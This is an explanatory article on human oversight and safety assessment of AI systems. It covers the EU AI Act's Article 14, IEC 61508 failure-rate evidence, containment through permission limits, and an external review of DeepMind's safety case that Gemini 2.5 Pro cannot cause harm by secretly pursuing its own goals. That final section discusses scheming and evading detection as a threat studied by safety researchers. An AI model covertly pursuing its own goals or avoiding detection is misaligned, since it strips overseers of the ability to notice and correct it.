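The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks judge credit. Under Article 14, companies have to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard their answers and stop them. The article doesn't require anyone to predict individual failures, and it sets no minimum accuracy for forecasts. In practice, though, overseers need some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong to decide which ones to disregard.

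These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The trade association Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products.

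IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, has four levels of reliability, and the most dangerous applications need the highest. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) examines how AI could meet the standard. The standard advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three levels, because a control system that changes itself in response to a fault becomes unpredictable.

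Braband and Schäbe argue that an AI system can meet the standard's predictability requirement if its behavior is statistically predictable. Ordinary software does the same thing every time, so engineers try to remove its faults during development. An AI system will sometimes be wrong no matter how carefully it is built, so Braband and Schäbe would count its errors toward the total rate of dangerous failures that the standard allows. Engineers would need to estimate accurately how often dangerous errors happen, but they wouldn't need to predict when the next one will occur.

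Getting that estimate from experience alone takes a very long time. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, and the risk is constant, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest level, which would take a single system about 340 years, and 300 million for the highest, which would take about 34,000 years.

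Ten thousand copies could together run for 300 million hours in under three and a half years, but those hours could be combined as evidence only if the copies all worked in similar conditions and didn't share failures that those conditions didn't trigger. A major update would also make the earlier hours weaker evidence. Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors have to examine the model itself as well as its record.

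### Testing and containment instead of prediction

Developers can also try to limit the harm from failures they can't predict. They can test a system widely, release it to a few users first, restrict what it can access and keep a way to undo its actions. An overseer then only needs to know the worst thing the system could do with its permissions. For example, a shopping agent with a $50 spending limit can't lose more than that, whatever mistake it makes.

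This is a good reason not to demand accurate predictions for every use of AI. This approach works best when harm is small, slow and reversible. However, the spending limit has to cover all the copies together, because 10,000 agents that make the same mistake could lose $500,000.

Relying on a person to override the system is a weaker form of containment. Braband and Schäbe note that an assistance system normally needs no safety level of its own if a human can always override it. But the person has to recognize the failure in time, so it still depends on the human judgment that oversight was supposed to support.

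*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals within the company. It reasoned that, to do so, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled people. The company relied on tests of Gemini's abilities, which suggested that the model lacked this combination.

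The outside reviewers doubted that severe harm requires such skill, and gave two examples from software. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In each case, one bad change passed through ordinary controls and did its damage before people could contain it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

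The reviewers used three factors to judge how careful the developer should be, which car engineers also use: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it and how well someone could control it. A model with access to widely used products could score badly on all three, even if it failed only through ordinary unreliability. Containing failures therefore requires separate forecasts of how far a failure could spread and whether anyone could stop it in time.

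Test results also go out of date. Developers are working to give models a better understanding of their situation because it makes them more useful, and this could undermine a safety argument that depends on models lacking that understanding. The reviewers therefore recommended that a safety case state what behavior would invalidate it. If developers agree on those behaviors before they deploy a system, an overseer who sees one has a clear reason to withdraw the system.
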